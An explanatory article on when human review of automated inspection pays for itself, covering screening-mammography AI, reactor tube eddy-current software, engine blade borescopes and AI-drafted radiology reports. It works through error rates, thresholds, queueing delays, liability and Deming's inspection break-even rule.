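# When human review of machine inspection pays, and when it can be dropped

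## Machine inspection, human review and the errors each makes

Machine inspection uses software to search images or sensor readings for signs of disease or damage. Hospitals use it on X-rays and scans, nuclear plants on signals from steam generator tubes, and engine shops on pictures of turbine blades. In most of these places, a person still does *review*, checking some or all of the machine's output and sometimes changing it. Review becomes *repair* when the person corrects or completes a machine draft instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Both take skilled time, and the reviewer usually changes nothing because most inspected items are sound. Whether the time is well spent depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the reviewer notices, and how serious the remaining errors are.

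### What the machine puts out

Software that reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast) usually outlines any suspicious area and attaches a score. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product that gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. To turn that score into a finding, someone has to choose a threshold, say 23, and treat every mammogram at or above it as suspicious.

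In a pressurized water reactor, thin metal tubes separate the reactor's coolant from the water that becomes steam. Inspectors pull a coil through each tube. The coil sets up small electric currents (eddy currents) in the tube wall, and a crack disturbs them. *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes Argonne National Laboratory's tests of a widely used program for reading these signals. The program first marks signals above a set voltage (0.3 volts in one early setup), then tests them against rules about their shape. It reports damage as a line giving the tube, the position, the voltage, the estimated depth and a code for the kind of damage, and a tube with no line has passed.

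For engine parts, the machine's output can be closer to a decision on whether the part passes. Aviation Week describes a GE system that selects an image, checks it for cracks or missing coating, and compares any damage with the company's limits for keeping the part in service. The Blade Inspection Tool that GE Aerospace (2025) announced for narrowbody engines only guides technicians to the turbine-blade images they should review. If technicians look only at those images, the tool in effect passes every image it leaves out.

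### Ten thousand items

All these outputs reduce to two kinds. A *clear* means the machine found no defect or disease. A *flag* means one may be present. A *miss* is a real defect in an item the machine cleared, and a *false call* is a flag on a sound item.

*Prevalence* is the share of inspected items that have the defect. *Sensitivity* is the share of defective items that the machine flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound items that it clears.

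In an invented example, a machine with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity inspects 10,000 items, of which 60 (0.6%) are defective and 9,940 are sound. That prevalence is realistic for breast screening. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, put the typical figure in European programmes that screen every two years at 0.5% of screens. The machine flags 54 of the defective items (90%) and misses 6. It wrongly flags 497 of the sound items (5%) and clears the other 9,443.

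| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Sound | 497 | 9,443 | 9,940 |
| Total | 551 | 9,449 | 10,000 |

How often is this machine wrong? Of all its outputs, 503 are wrong, or 5.03%. Of its clears, 6 in 9,449 are wrong, or 0.0635%. Of its flags, 497 in 551 are wrong, or 90%. A salesman who quotes the clears and a critic who quotes the flags are both telling the truth about the same machine. "The error rate" therefore means nothing until one names the group of outputs, and *error rate* (e) here always means the share of a stated group that is wrong. (Medical papers call the rate among clears the false omission rate, and the rate among flags the false discovery rate.)

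The overall error rate is the least useful of the three figures. A program that cleared every item without looking would find nothing, yet it would be wrong on only 0.6% of items, a much lower overall error rate than this machine's. That 0.6% is a sensible baseline for the machine's clears, whose error rate of 0.0635% is about a ninth as high.

These rates depend on prevalence as well as on the machine. If prevalence doubles to 1.2% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the machine misses 12 items. The share of clears that are wrong doubles to about 0.13%, while the share of flags that are wrong falls to 82%.

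Published claims sometimes treat a rate measured on one group as if it described another. *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope* (Alhart, 2024) reports better defect recognition for borescopes, the cameras that inspectors thread into an engine. Recall (sensitivity) rose by 33.6%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, rose by 13.5%, which the announcement presents as a fall of more than 13% in false alerts. But higher precision doesn't imply fewer false alerts, because the number of flags can also rise. Suppose the old version found 50 of 100 defects and 40% of its flags were right, so that it made 75 false alerts. If both figures rise by the stated percentages, the new version finds about 67 defects and makes about 80 false alerts. It is a better product, but inspectors have slightly more false alerts to dismiss.

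### Moving the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold chooses how to divide the errors between misses and false calls. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) show this tradeoff on real records in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They scored 114,229 screening mammograms with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year, and counted what would have happened if every exam at or below a given score had gone unread. Cancer followed within 12 months of 864 exams (0.76%). The table gives their counts at three thresholds, treating every exam above the threshold as flagged.

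| Threshold | Exams cleared | Cancers missed | Clears that are wrong | Flags that are wrong | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41,127 | 49 | 0.12% | 98.9% | 94% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 85,220 | 223 | 0.26% | 97.8% | 74% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 107,506 | 475 | 0.44% | 94.2% | 45% | 94% |

Misses grow almost tenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the share of clears that are wrong stays under half a percent. A reader who saw only "99.56% of clears are correct" would be unlikely to guess that the machine had missed more than half of the cancers. When defects are rare, the percentage of clears that are correct always looks good, so it helps to ask for the number of misses as well.

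A small change in a machine's cut-off score can matter. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) applied two cut-offs, 9.57 and 9.71 on a scale from 0 to 10, to 257,671 Danish mammograms. At the higher cut-off, the machine found 1,197 of 2,041 cancers instead of 1,301, and the share of exams it would have recalled for further tests fell from 4.0% to 2.7%, or roughly thirty fewer recalls for each additional cancer missed. At both cut-offs, 99.7% of the exams it cleared were cleared correctly.

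The same cut-off can also produce different flag rates on different equipment. At a cut-off of 23, Blum and colleagues found that the software flagged 23.5% of mammograms from a Siemens device and 5.0% of those from a Philips device. Raising the Siemens cut-off to 37 nearly halved the flags and lost 2 of 74 cancers. Lowering the Philips cut-off to 16 raised the flags to 8.4% and gained 4 of 35 cancers. The cancer counts are small, so I would not rely on the exact cut-offs, but the gap in flag rates is far too large to be chance.

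In the NRC tests, lowering the voltage thresholds slightly found no more flaws in the trial tubes but measurably increased false calls, especially where plates support the tubes. Raising the thresholds at a later stage made the program miss some shallow flaws. A program with fixed thresholds also fails to report any signal that falls below them or fits none of its rules, even if the signal is obvious to a human analyst, who could still report it.

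A single sensitivity figure is not enough for physical flaws, because a deep crack is easier to find than a shallow one. Engineers therefore use the *probability of detection* (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given kind and size, and plot it as a curve that rises with size. A POD curve should be reported with its false-call rate, because lowering the detection threshold raises the whole curve but also produces more false calls. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) therefore sets three detection methods to the same false-call rate before comparing their POD.

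### The reviewer's errors

People also miss things and make false calls. In the records Bernstein and colleagues used, radiologists had recalled 9,892 of the 114,229 women. Of those recalled, 716 had cancer and 9,176 did not, so 93% of the recalls were false calls. The radiologists also passed 148 women who received a cancer diagnosis within the year. Their sensitivity was 83% and their specificity 92%.

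The value of human review depends on how the reviewer's errors overlap with the machine's. At the 0.20 threshold, the model cleared 223 women with cancer, of whom the radiologists had recalled 141 and missed 82. The *catch rate* (d) is the chance that a reviewer notices and corrects a wrong output, here 141 in 223, or 63%. The *false-change rate* (a) is the chance that a reviewer changes a correct output. The radiologists had recalled 5,803 of the 84,997 healthy women whom the model cleared, or 6.8%. At these rates, reviewing the cleared cases would have found 141 cancers and led to 5,803 needless recalls. Both rates only approximate those of an actual review, because the radiologists read the films without knowing the model's result, and knowing it can change a reading.

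Seeing the software's output can change radiologists' decisions a good deal. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, illustrate this with two cases, which don't show the average effect. When reading alone, 4 of 14 radiologists recalled a woman with an invasive cancer, and 11 of 14 did when they had the software's outlines and scores. For a woman without cancer, recalls fell from 12 of 14 to 7.

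Reviewers also throw out correct flags. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), pairs of readers settled disputed cases from two London screening centres. They overruled 93 flags on women who had cancer or later developed it. Some of these flags were right only by luck, because the software had not located the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked its position. An *escaped error* is a wrong output that passes every check and that someone then acts on.

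### Who looks at what

Organisations combine a machine and a human reviewer in five main ways. The table applies each to the 10,000 items and shows which machine errors reach the reviewer.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Misses within a person's reach | False calls within a person's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything, with the machine as an aid | 10,000 | 6 | 497 |
| A person checks every machine output | 10,000 | 6 | 497 |
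| A person checks flags only | 551 | 0 | 497 |
| The machine replaces one of two independent readers | 10,000 instead of 20,000, plus disputed cases | 6 | 497 |
| Nobody reads the clears; the usual one or two readers take the rest | 551 or 1,102 | 0 | 497 |

Reading every item is a different job from checking every machine output, though both take the same number of readings. A person reading inspects the item and may glance at the machine's marks, while a person checking starts from the machine's answer and looks for a reason to change it. Schiaffino and colleagues recommend that radiologists treat current breast-imaging software as an optional aid, which they may overrule without explanation. The reactor-tube program in the NRC tests can be set to stop at each detected signal, which puts the flags before an analyst, or at the end of each tube, which gives the analyst a chance to look at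 all of them. It can also run through to final results with nobody involved.

Replacing one of two human readers with a machine suits places that already inspect everything twice, as many European breast screening programmes and American reactor operators do. It halves the number of routine human readings, but the machine and the remaining reader disagree more often than two people would, and somebody has to settle the disputes. In the trial by Warren and colleagues, human readings fell from 91,204 to 45,602, while disputed or otherwise referred cases rose from 3,449 to 5,283. Some simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed had much larger increases, up to about 300%.

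No person sees a cleared item, whether people check only the machine's flags or simply leave its clears unread. The two arrangements handle the remaining items differently. When people check flags, they judge the particular spot that the machine marked. When they leave the clears unread, the machine removes the items it scores as clearly normal, and everything else goes through ordinary inspection. The threshold is then usually low, so a "flag" means little more than "not obviously normal", and far more than 551 items in 10,000 may remain. Sossavi and colleagues found studies in which the machine removed between about 20% and 70% of exams. In some of these studies, it also recalled the highest-scoring women with no human reading. Vara, a Berlin company, now has European certification for a product that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, and describes it as the first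 of its kind in breast screening.

The table's last two columns can vary independently because reviewing clears and reviewing flags are separate decisions. A person who reads all 9,449 clears can correct at most 6 outputs, one for every 1,575 readings. A person who reads the 551 flags can correct up to 497, about nine in ten. Correcting a clear finds a cancer or a crack that would have gone untreated, while correcting a flag spares someone a needless biopsy or prevents the removal of a sound part. An inspection service can sensibly do either review without the other. It might review only the flags or, where every flag leads to a cheap and more accurate second test anyway, only the clears.

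## What review costs, and what errors cost

Whether people should review the items a machine clears, the items it flags, or both depends on the cost of the review and the cost of the errors it prevents. The reviewer's time is the most visible cost, but some other costs rise when review stops.

| Cost | What drives it | If people stop reviewing clears |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine | Mostly fixed, plus a little per item | No change |
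| Reviewer minutes | Number of items reviewed | Falls |
| Training and qualification | Number of reviewers | Falls only if the service needs fewer reviewers |
| Delay | Items reviewed, and how busy the reviewers are | Falls |
| False changes | Number of correct outputs reviewed | Falls |
| Escaped errors | Wrong outputs that nobody corrects | Rises |
| Monitoring | Mostly fixed | Rises |

Running the machine on one more image costs very little. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, used a laptop to run a program that drafts chest X-ray reports in one or two seconds per image. Buying the software and connecting it to a hospital's systems costs far more, but unless the vendor charges by the scan, that cost hardly depends on the number of images.

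Review time grows with the number of items. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) says that Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported on 145,063 chest X-rays in a year. One minute on each would take about 2,400 hours. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is true. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays that partly supports this. AI cut the reading time for normal images from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds but saved no time on images with findings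 (18.4 seconds without it, 18.6 with it).

Training a reviewer costs the same whether they check ten images a day or a hundred. The Changi radiologists attended a session on the new software and then had a month to get used to it. A service that stops reviewing the images the machine clears, but still reviews the ones it flags, pays most of this cost anyway, and its reviewers get less practice.

Delay matters most when somebody could have acted on the machine's output at once. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that ran silently at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, and searched machine-drafted X-ray reports for unexpected collapsed lungs. Its flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists alerted the treating doctors after a median of 24.5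 minutes. One patient with a large collapsed lung went home after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

Review can introduce errors by changing correct results. In the mammography records that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, having radiologists read the exams the model cleared would have led to 41 needless recalls for each extra cancer found. Each recall means more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, which a count of reading time leaves out.

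A service that stops reviewing clears still needs someone to check a sample of them to monitor its error rate. The size of that sample depends on how precisely the service wants to know the rate and hardly at all on its volume, so large services gain more from stopping review. Suppose it costs $2 to review a clear and $60,000 a year to monitor unreviewed ones. A service with 20,000 clears a year loses $20,000 by stopping, even if no error escapes. One with 200,000 clears saves $340,000, minus the cost of the extra errors that escape.

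### The price of a reviewer's minute

The cost of a minute of review is the value of what the reviewer would otherwise have done with it, so salary is often a poor guide. The cost is close to zero if reviewers on fixed salaries have time to spare, but it can be far more than their pay if reviewers are scarce. Bai and colleagues cite figures of 1.9 radiologists per million people in low-income countries and 97.9 in high-income ones. Where there are only about two radiologists per million people, rechecking a scan the machine has cleared may mean that another patient's scan goes unread.

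Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, worked out how this cost depends on the length of the queue. In their model, tasks arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each needs an average of m hours of a person's attention. The team has a capacity C, the hours of attention it can supply per hour. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

W = λq / [2C(C − λm)]

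Here q is the average of the *squared* time per task, so a few very long tasks lengthen the wait more than many short ones that add up to the same total. The wait grows without limit as the team's spare capacity, C − λm, shrinks towards zero.

The effect is easier to see with numbers. Suppose one reviewer takes three minutes per item on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes. The formula gives these waits:

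| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Extra wait per item if every review takes one second longer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 95 seconds |

The extra second costs the same in salary in all three rows. But at 90% busy, adding one second to every review makes the average item wait 95 seconds longer. Such waits can be expensive. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) carries an announcement by the radiology software company Aidoc, which cites an estimate that CT turnaround times can add up to 150 minutes to a patient's stay.

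Bartolucci and Vivo call this cost of delaying other work θ (theta), per hour of review. They then ask how long a sensible reviewer would spend on a machine draft that has a probability π of being wrong. Let K be the loss if an error escapes, and κ (kappa) the rate at which review finds errors. At first, review reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ, so it is worth starting only if κKπ is greater than θ, or equivalently if π is above θ/(κK). Above that threshold, the best review time is (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ), which rises more and more slowly as the risk grows.

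In their worked example, κ and K are both 2 and tasks arrive at the same rate throughout. Only the mix of drafts changes, from mostly medium-risk drafts to more high-risk ones. Riskier drafts take longer to check and cause more rework, so the team goes from 50% busy to 62% busy. The cost θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316, and the threshold for starting a review rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would get about 19 minutes of review in the first case and none in the second. At a 50% chance, the time falls from 46 minutes to 13. In this model, reviewers spend less time on a draft with the same risk because other tasks are waiting, not because they are lazy or overconfident.

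These numbers are illustrative, and an escaped error in the example does only as much harm as one task waiting for four hours. A missed cancer does vastly more harm, so the threshold for reading a mammogram would be far below 10%. But the threshold is proportional to θ for any value of K, so a queue that triples θ also triples the threshold. That could matter for clears, where the error rate may be well under 0.1%. The model also treats a team as a single worker. A real department with several interchangeable readers would have shorter waits at the same workload, although its waits would also climb steeply near full capacity.

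Dropping an unproductive review helps most in a busy service, because everything still in the queue moves faster. A service that skips worthwhile reviews because its queue is long may need another reviewer, since adding capacity lowers θ.

### What a miss costs

The cost of a miss is the extra loss from finding the defect later, or never, instead of now. It is usually much less than the full cost of the disease or failure, because the next inspection often finds the defect in time. To estimate this cost, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, estimates the probability and extra loss of each, multiplies the two, and adds up the results.

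Suppose an inspection misses a crack in a turbine blade (the figures here are invented). In 90% of such cases, the next inspection finds the crack at no extra cost. In 9.9%, the airline has to remove the engine early, at a cost of $400,000. In the remaining 0.1%, the blade fails in flight, and the damage and injuries cost $50 million. The expected cost of a miss is $39,600 for early removals plus $50,000 for accidents, or $89,600. More than half of that comes from accidents, which follow only one miss in a thousand. The probability of an accident is also the hardest to estimate, and doubling it to 0.2% would raise the expected cost of a miss to almost $140,000.

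The main loss from a missed cancer is health. Health economists usually measure it in years of life, count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and multiply the total by a sum of money per year. They then add the extra cost of treating the disease at a later stage.

The organisation that decides on review may pay only part of the cost of a missed error. If insurance covers all but $1 million of the blade accident, the airline's own expected cost per miss is $40,600, less than half of society's. A hospital that misses a cancer doesn't bear the patient's loss of health, and another hospital may pay for the later treatment. Bartolucci and Vivo note that staff time can be undercounted in a similar way. If escaped errors create work for customers, auditors or other departments, the machine looks cheaper than it is.

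The bias can also run the other way. A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, while a needless biopsy harms the patient but may earn the hospital a fee. Such a hospital will give too much weight to misses relative to false calls, and may pay for review that does patients little good. The calculation is therefore worth doing twice, once with the operator's costs and once with everyone's. If only the operator's version favours dropping review, dropping it would save the operator money at other people's expense.

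### Who is liable after a disagreement

Legal risk depends on what the reviewer did as well as on the harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, explains that traditional doctrine holds the clinician liable, but software makes it harder to divide blame between clinician, developer and hospital. Radiologists also disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey described in *Radiologist burnout* (2026), 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

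Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge a doctor who followed or rejected a machine's advice. They analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Physicians were included because they serve as court experts in German malpractice cases. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which chemotherapy had harmed a patient. Software had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

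All three groups judged a doctor who rejected advice to give standard care as less reasonable than one who accepted it. When the software recommended nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting the advice came out about equal. Arranging the American averages by the dose the patient received shows how much the software's backing counted:

| Dose given | Software recommended this dose | Software recommended the other dose |
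|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated about 0.4 points higher when their dose matched the software's recommendation, whichever dose they gave, and about 0.3 points higher when they gave the standard dose. The doctor with the lowest rating had gone against both the software's recommendation and usual practice.

A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag could be in a similar position, and *Radiologist burnout* adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. This gives reviewers a selfish reason to let doubtful flags stand, even if that harms the patient. The evidence is indirect, though, because the case concerned a drug dose and participants rated reasonableness instead of reaching a verdict. Experience may also weaken the effect. Radiologists interviewed for a 2026 NHS study, *Patient and staff acceptability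 of an artificial intelligence software*, worried about liability before their hospital introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays. Some were wary of overriding it at first but soon became comfortable doing so.

### Accepting, repairing or starting again

Much of the newer software drafts a report that a radiologist can accept, correct or discard. A draft can save writing time, but the radiologist can't safely spend less time looking at the image.

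Suppose a radiologist needs one minute to look at an X-ray and two minutes to dictate a report, three minutes in all. Reading a draft takes half a minute, so looking at the X-ray and accepting a good draft takes 1.5 minutes. If the draft has small faults that take a minute to repair, the total is 2.5 minutes. Discarding the draft and dictating a new report brings the total to 3.5 minutes, which is longer than working without a draft. The radiologist should repair a draft only if that takes less than the two minutes needed to dictate a new one.

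| | Minutes | Share of good drafts | Share of poor drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1.5 | 70% | 20% |
| Repair | 2.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Discard and dictate | 3.5 | 10% | 60% |
| Average time per report | | 1.9 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Later work on escaped errors | | 0.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Total | | 2.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

"Good drafts" come from the better program and "poor drafts" from the worse one. The second-last row assumes that, with either program, an extra 2% of reports go out with an error that takes 15 minutes to fix. The better program still saves 0.8 minutes per report. The worse one seems to save a little time, but it takes longer than having no draft once the later corrections are counted.

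Bartolucci and Vivo state that, for machine drafts to save time, review plus expected rework must take less time than doing the job by hand. Drafts that meet this condition may still not shorten the average wait. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts later need an average of two hours and twenty minutes of rework, so the average time per task falls to 51 minutes. By their formula, if the manual team is 50% busy, switching to drafts raises the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. If the team is 90% busy, the wait falls from about five hours to about three. In this example, drafts shorten the wait only when the manual team is more than about 76% busy.

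Real drafts can also be slow to edit. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report. Machine-written impressions took 18.3 seconds to edit, against 12.2 seconds for the radiologists' baseline, and readers changed about twelve words instead of six. The readers edited existing text in both cases, so the experiment shows that the machine's drafts needed more editing than the radiologists' did, but it doesn't compare editing a machine's draft with writing from scratch.

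### What happened when radiologists used drafts

The largest live study described here was at Northwestern, where the hospital system built its own model. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote using the model's drafts with an equal number that the same radiologists had written earlier without drafts. Bai and colleagues ran a prospective study on 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist started from a draft and another worked without one, and a senior radiologist finalised the report. At Changi, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without help, then reported the same images at least four weeks later using commercial software from Lunit and DeepTek. The software suggested findings and turned the ones they accepted into a report. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) contains the developers' own assessment of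 a system that drafts CT reports.

| Study | Time without a draft | Time with a draft | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (Northwestern) | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | Later corrections to 0.13% of reports before, 0.14% after |
| Bai and colleagues | 148 seconds | 121 seconds | Mean quality score rose from 4.12 to 4.36 |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 2 minutes (median) | 32 seconds (median) | Accuracy not measured |
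| *NV-Reason-CT* | 26.3 minutes | 13.1 minutes | Accuracy not measured |

The savings range from 15% to 73%, and the larger ones come from weaker comparisons. At Changi, the assisted session always came second, so the radiologists had already seen every image. They had to use the new tool, and a different computer system recorded their times in each session. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for normal X-rays, but only to 68 seconds for those with three or more findings. The radiologists still checked the software's suggested findings, and removed at least one in 46.7% of cases. Average waiting time fell even further than reporting time, but the software also reordered the worklist, and the study can't separate the effect of reordering from that of faster reporting.

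The Northwestern result is more modest and more believable. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no comparable change in speed. But the 29-second saving is a statistically adjusted average, and the hospital's estimate of the total time saved, just over 63 hours, works out to about 19 seconds per report. Radiologists could also choose whether to use a draft, and may have done so for easier X-rays. They finished sooner even though they edited the drafts heavily, making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays.

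Blinded colleagues at Northwestern reviewed 800 of the reports and found no difference in accuracy between those written with and without drafts. Later corrections, 16 before and 17 after, are weaker evidence because a hospital corrects only the errors that somebody notices. A much larger peer review, commissioned by Aidoc, suggests how many go unnoticed. Independent specialists rated more than 20,000 reports written with and without First Read, Aidoc's investigational drafting software. According to the company's announcement in Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the specialists found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 4.8% of chest X-ray reports written without drafts. That is more than thirty times the correction rate at Northwestern, though the hospitals and methods differ.

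With First Read, the rate fell to 3.3% for chest X-rays, and from 4.4% to 2.4% for CT scans. If that holds up, the drop in escaped errors may be worth more than the minutes saved. But these are preliminary results from the company that makes the product. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes another study in which a model's drafts cut chest X-ray reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for several findings, but that study's corresponding author also worked for the company that developed the model.

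Unedited machine drafts now have error rates close to those of radiologists' reports on some measures. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found at least one wrong sentence in 12.3% of machine drafts and 11.0% of radiologists' reports, a difference that could be chance. In another chest X-ray study, which Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed, readers marked false findings in 11.3% of ratings of machine reports and 9.7% of ratings of radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%. The machine and the radiologist may still make different mistakes, and editing a draft removes only the mistakes that the radiologist notices.

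Time savings also vary between kinds of scan. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026) reports that AI assistance cut one experienced neuroradiologist's total time for 30 brain scans from 43 minutes to 28. Among the prostate imaging studies in the 2025 review *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, AI support cut reading time from 170 to 66 seconds in one and from 157 to 150 seconds in another, but raised it from 4.0 to 4.7 minutes in a third. Huang, Zhu and Ni found 101 studies of machine-written medical reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. A hospital that wants to know how much time machine drafts will save should time its own radiologists on its own mix of scans. It should also have someone who doesn't know which reports began as drafts count the errors left in the finished reports.

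## The error rate below which review no longer pays

Long before software read X-rays, manufacturers had to choose whether to inspect every part they bought or send all of them to the assembly line and repair the products that failed. An unchecked part is much like a part the machine has cleared, in that everyone treats it as sound and occasionally it isn't. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Fuera de crisis* (the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*), gives a rule for this choice that needs only three numbers.

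### Deming's all-or-none rule

Let p be the average share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part. Skipping inspection costs an average of pk₂ per part. The factory has to replace a bad part either way, so that cost cancels out. Inspection therefore saves money only when p is above k₁/k₂.

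Inspecting only some of the parts doesn't help. If the factory inspects a randomly chosen fraction f of them, the average cost per part is

f·k₁ + (1 − f)·pk₂

This is a straight line in f, so its lowest point is always at f = 0 or f = 1. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* extends the result to production lines with several inspection points. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage.

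The same defect rate can justify inspecting everything or inspecting nothing, depending on what inspection and repair cost. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a card game in which players deal 15 cards and every club counts as a defective part, so the defect rate p is 25%. If inspection costs $1 and a later repair costs $10, the break-even rate is 10%. Including replacements, inspecting everything then costs $20 on average, and inspecting nothing costs $42.50. If inspection costs $2 and a repair $5, the break-even rate rises to 40%, and inspecting everything costs $40 on average, compared with $28.75 for inspecting nothing.

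Deming gives several industrial examples:

| Item | Cost of a check | Cost of a defect let through | Break-even | Defect rate | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television circuits | $0.30 | $30 | 1% | 0.015% | Inspect none |
| Subassemblies | $24 | $780 | 3.1% | 2% | Inspect none |
| Coated rods | $0.07 | $15 | 0.47% | About 1% | Inspect all |
| Bank transactions | $0.25 | $500 | 0.05% | At least 0.1% | Inspect all |

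The television manufacturer was testing every circuit, which wasted almost 30 cents per circuit. For a set with 60 circuits, that came to nearly $18, close to a tenth of the cost of making the set.

The rule rests on several assumptions. The factory considers one kind of part at a time, has spares to replace bad ones, and tests the finished product before shipping it. A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. The inspection itself is error-free. The supplier's process is in *statistical control*, meaning that defects occur at random around a stable average.

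In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, compared the rule with several cases from manufacturing. In each case the factory's practice agreed with the rule, and full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they no longer needed to inspect every item. In several of Papadakis's cases, factories still hadn't reached that point after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

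A few chosen cases can't show how often factories get the decision right, and Deming's television manufacturer got it badly wrong. The cases where review has no end date are more instructive, because they suggest that the error rate may never fall far enough to justify dropping human review. An organisation that buys inspection software expecting to drop review in a few years should check that the purchase still makes sense if review continues for as long as it uses the software.

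### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

Two of Deming's assumptions don't hold for machine inspection. Usually no final test catches every miss before it does harm, so the calculation must use the full expected loss from a miss instead of the cost of a repair. Reviewers also make mistakes.

Deming writes that a checker in office work may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best, but he didn't apply this to his bank example. A checker who finds half of the errors prevents half of the loss, so the break-even error rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. Deming assumed an error rate of 0.1% for the bank, so checking everything would only break even instead of clearly saving money. For critical work, he preferred to have two people do the same calculation independently and have a machine compare their answers.

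A general formula needs five quantities. Let e be the error rate among the clears, d the catch rate and a the false-change rate. Let L be the loss from an escaped error, and F the cost of a false change, such as a needless recall. A review of one clear can then turn out in four ways:

| The clear is | The reviewer | Probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Corrects it | e·d | Saves L |
| Wrong | Leaves it | e·(1 − d) | None |
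| Right | Leaves it | (1 − e)·(1 − a) | None |
| Right | Changes it | (1 − e)·a | Costs F |

The review itself costs c in every row. Its average net gain is therefore

G = e·d·L − (1 − e)·a·F − c

Review breaks even when G is zero. Collecting the terms that contain e gives e·(d·L + a·F) = c + a·F, so the *break-even error rate* is

e* = (c + a·F) / (d·L + a·F)

With a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and a = 0), this reduces to c/L, which is Deming's rule. When errors are rare, the a·F in the denominator hardly matters. The break-even error rate is then close to the full cost of a review, including the average harm from false changes, divided by the average loss a review prevents when the clear is wrong.

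In one of Deming's examples, inspection damages some of the parts, which is a physical version of the false change. A company that made hard disks paid 7 cents to inspect each aluminium blank by eye, and a bad blank wasted $11 of later work. Those figures suggest a break-even error rate of 0.64%. But handling the blanks for inspection ruined 1% of them, at $2 each, which adds an average of 2 cents per inspection. If uninspected blanks escape that damage, the break-even rate rises to 0.82%.

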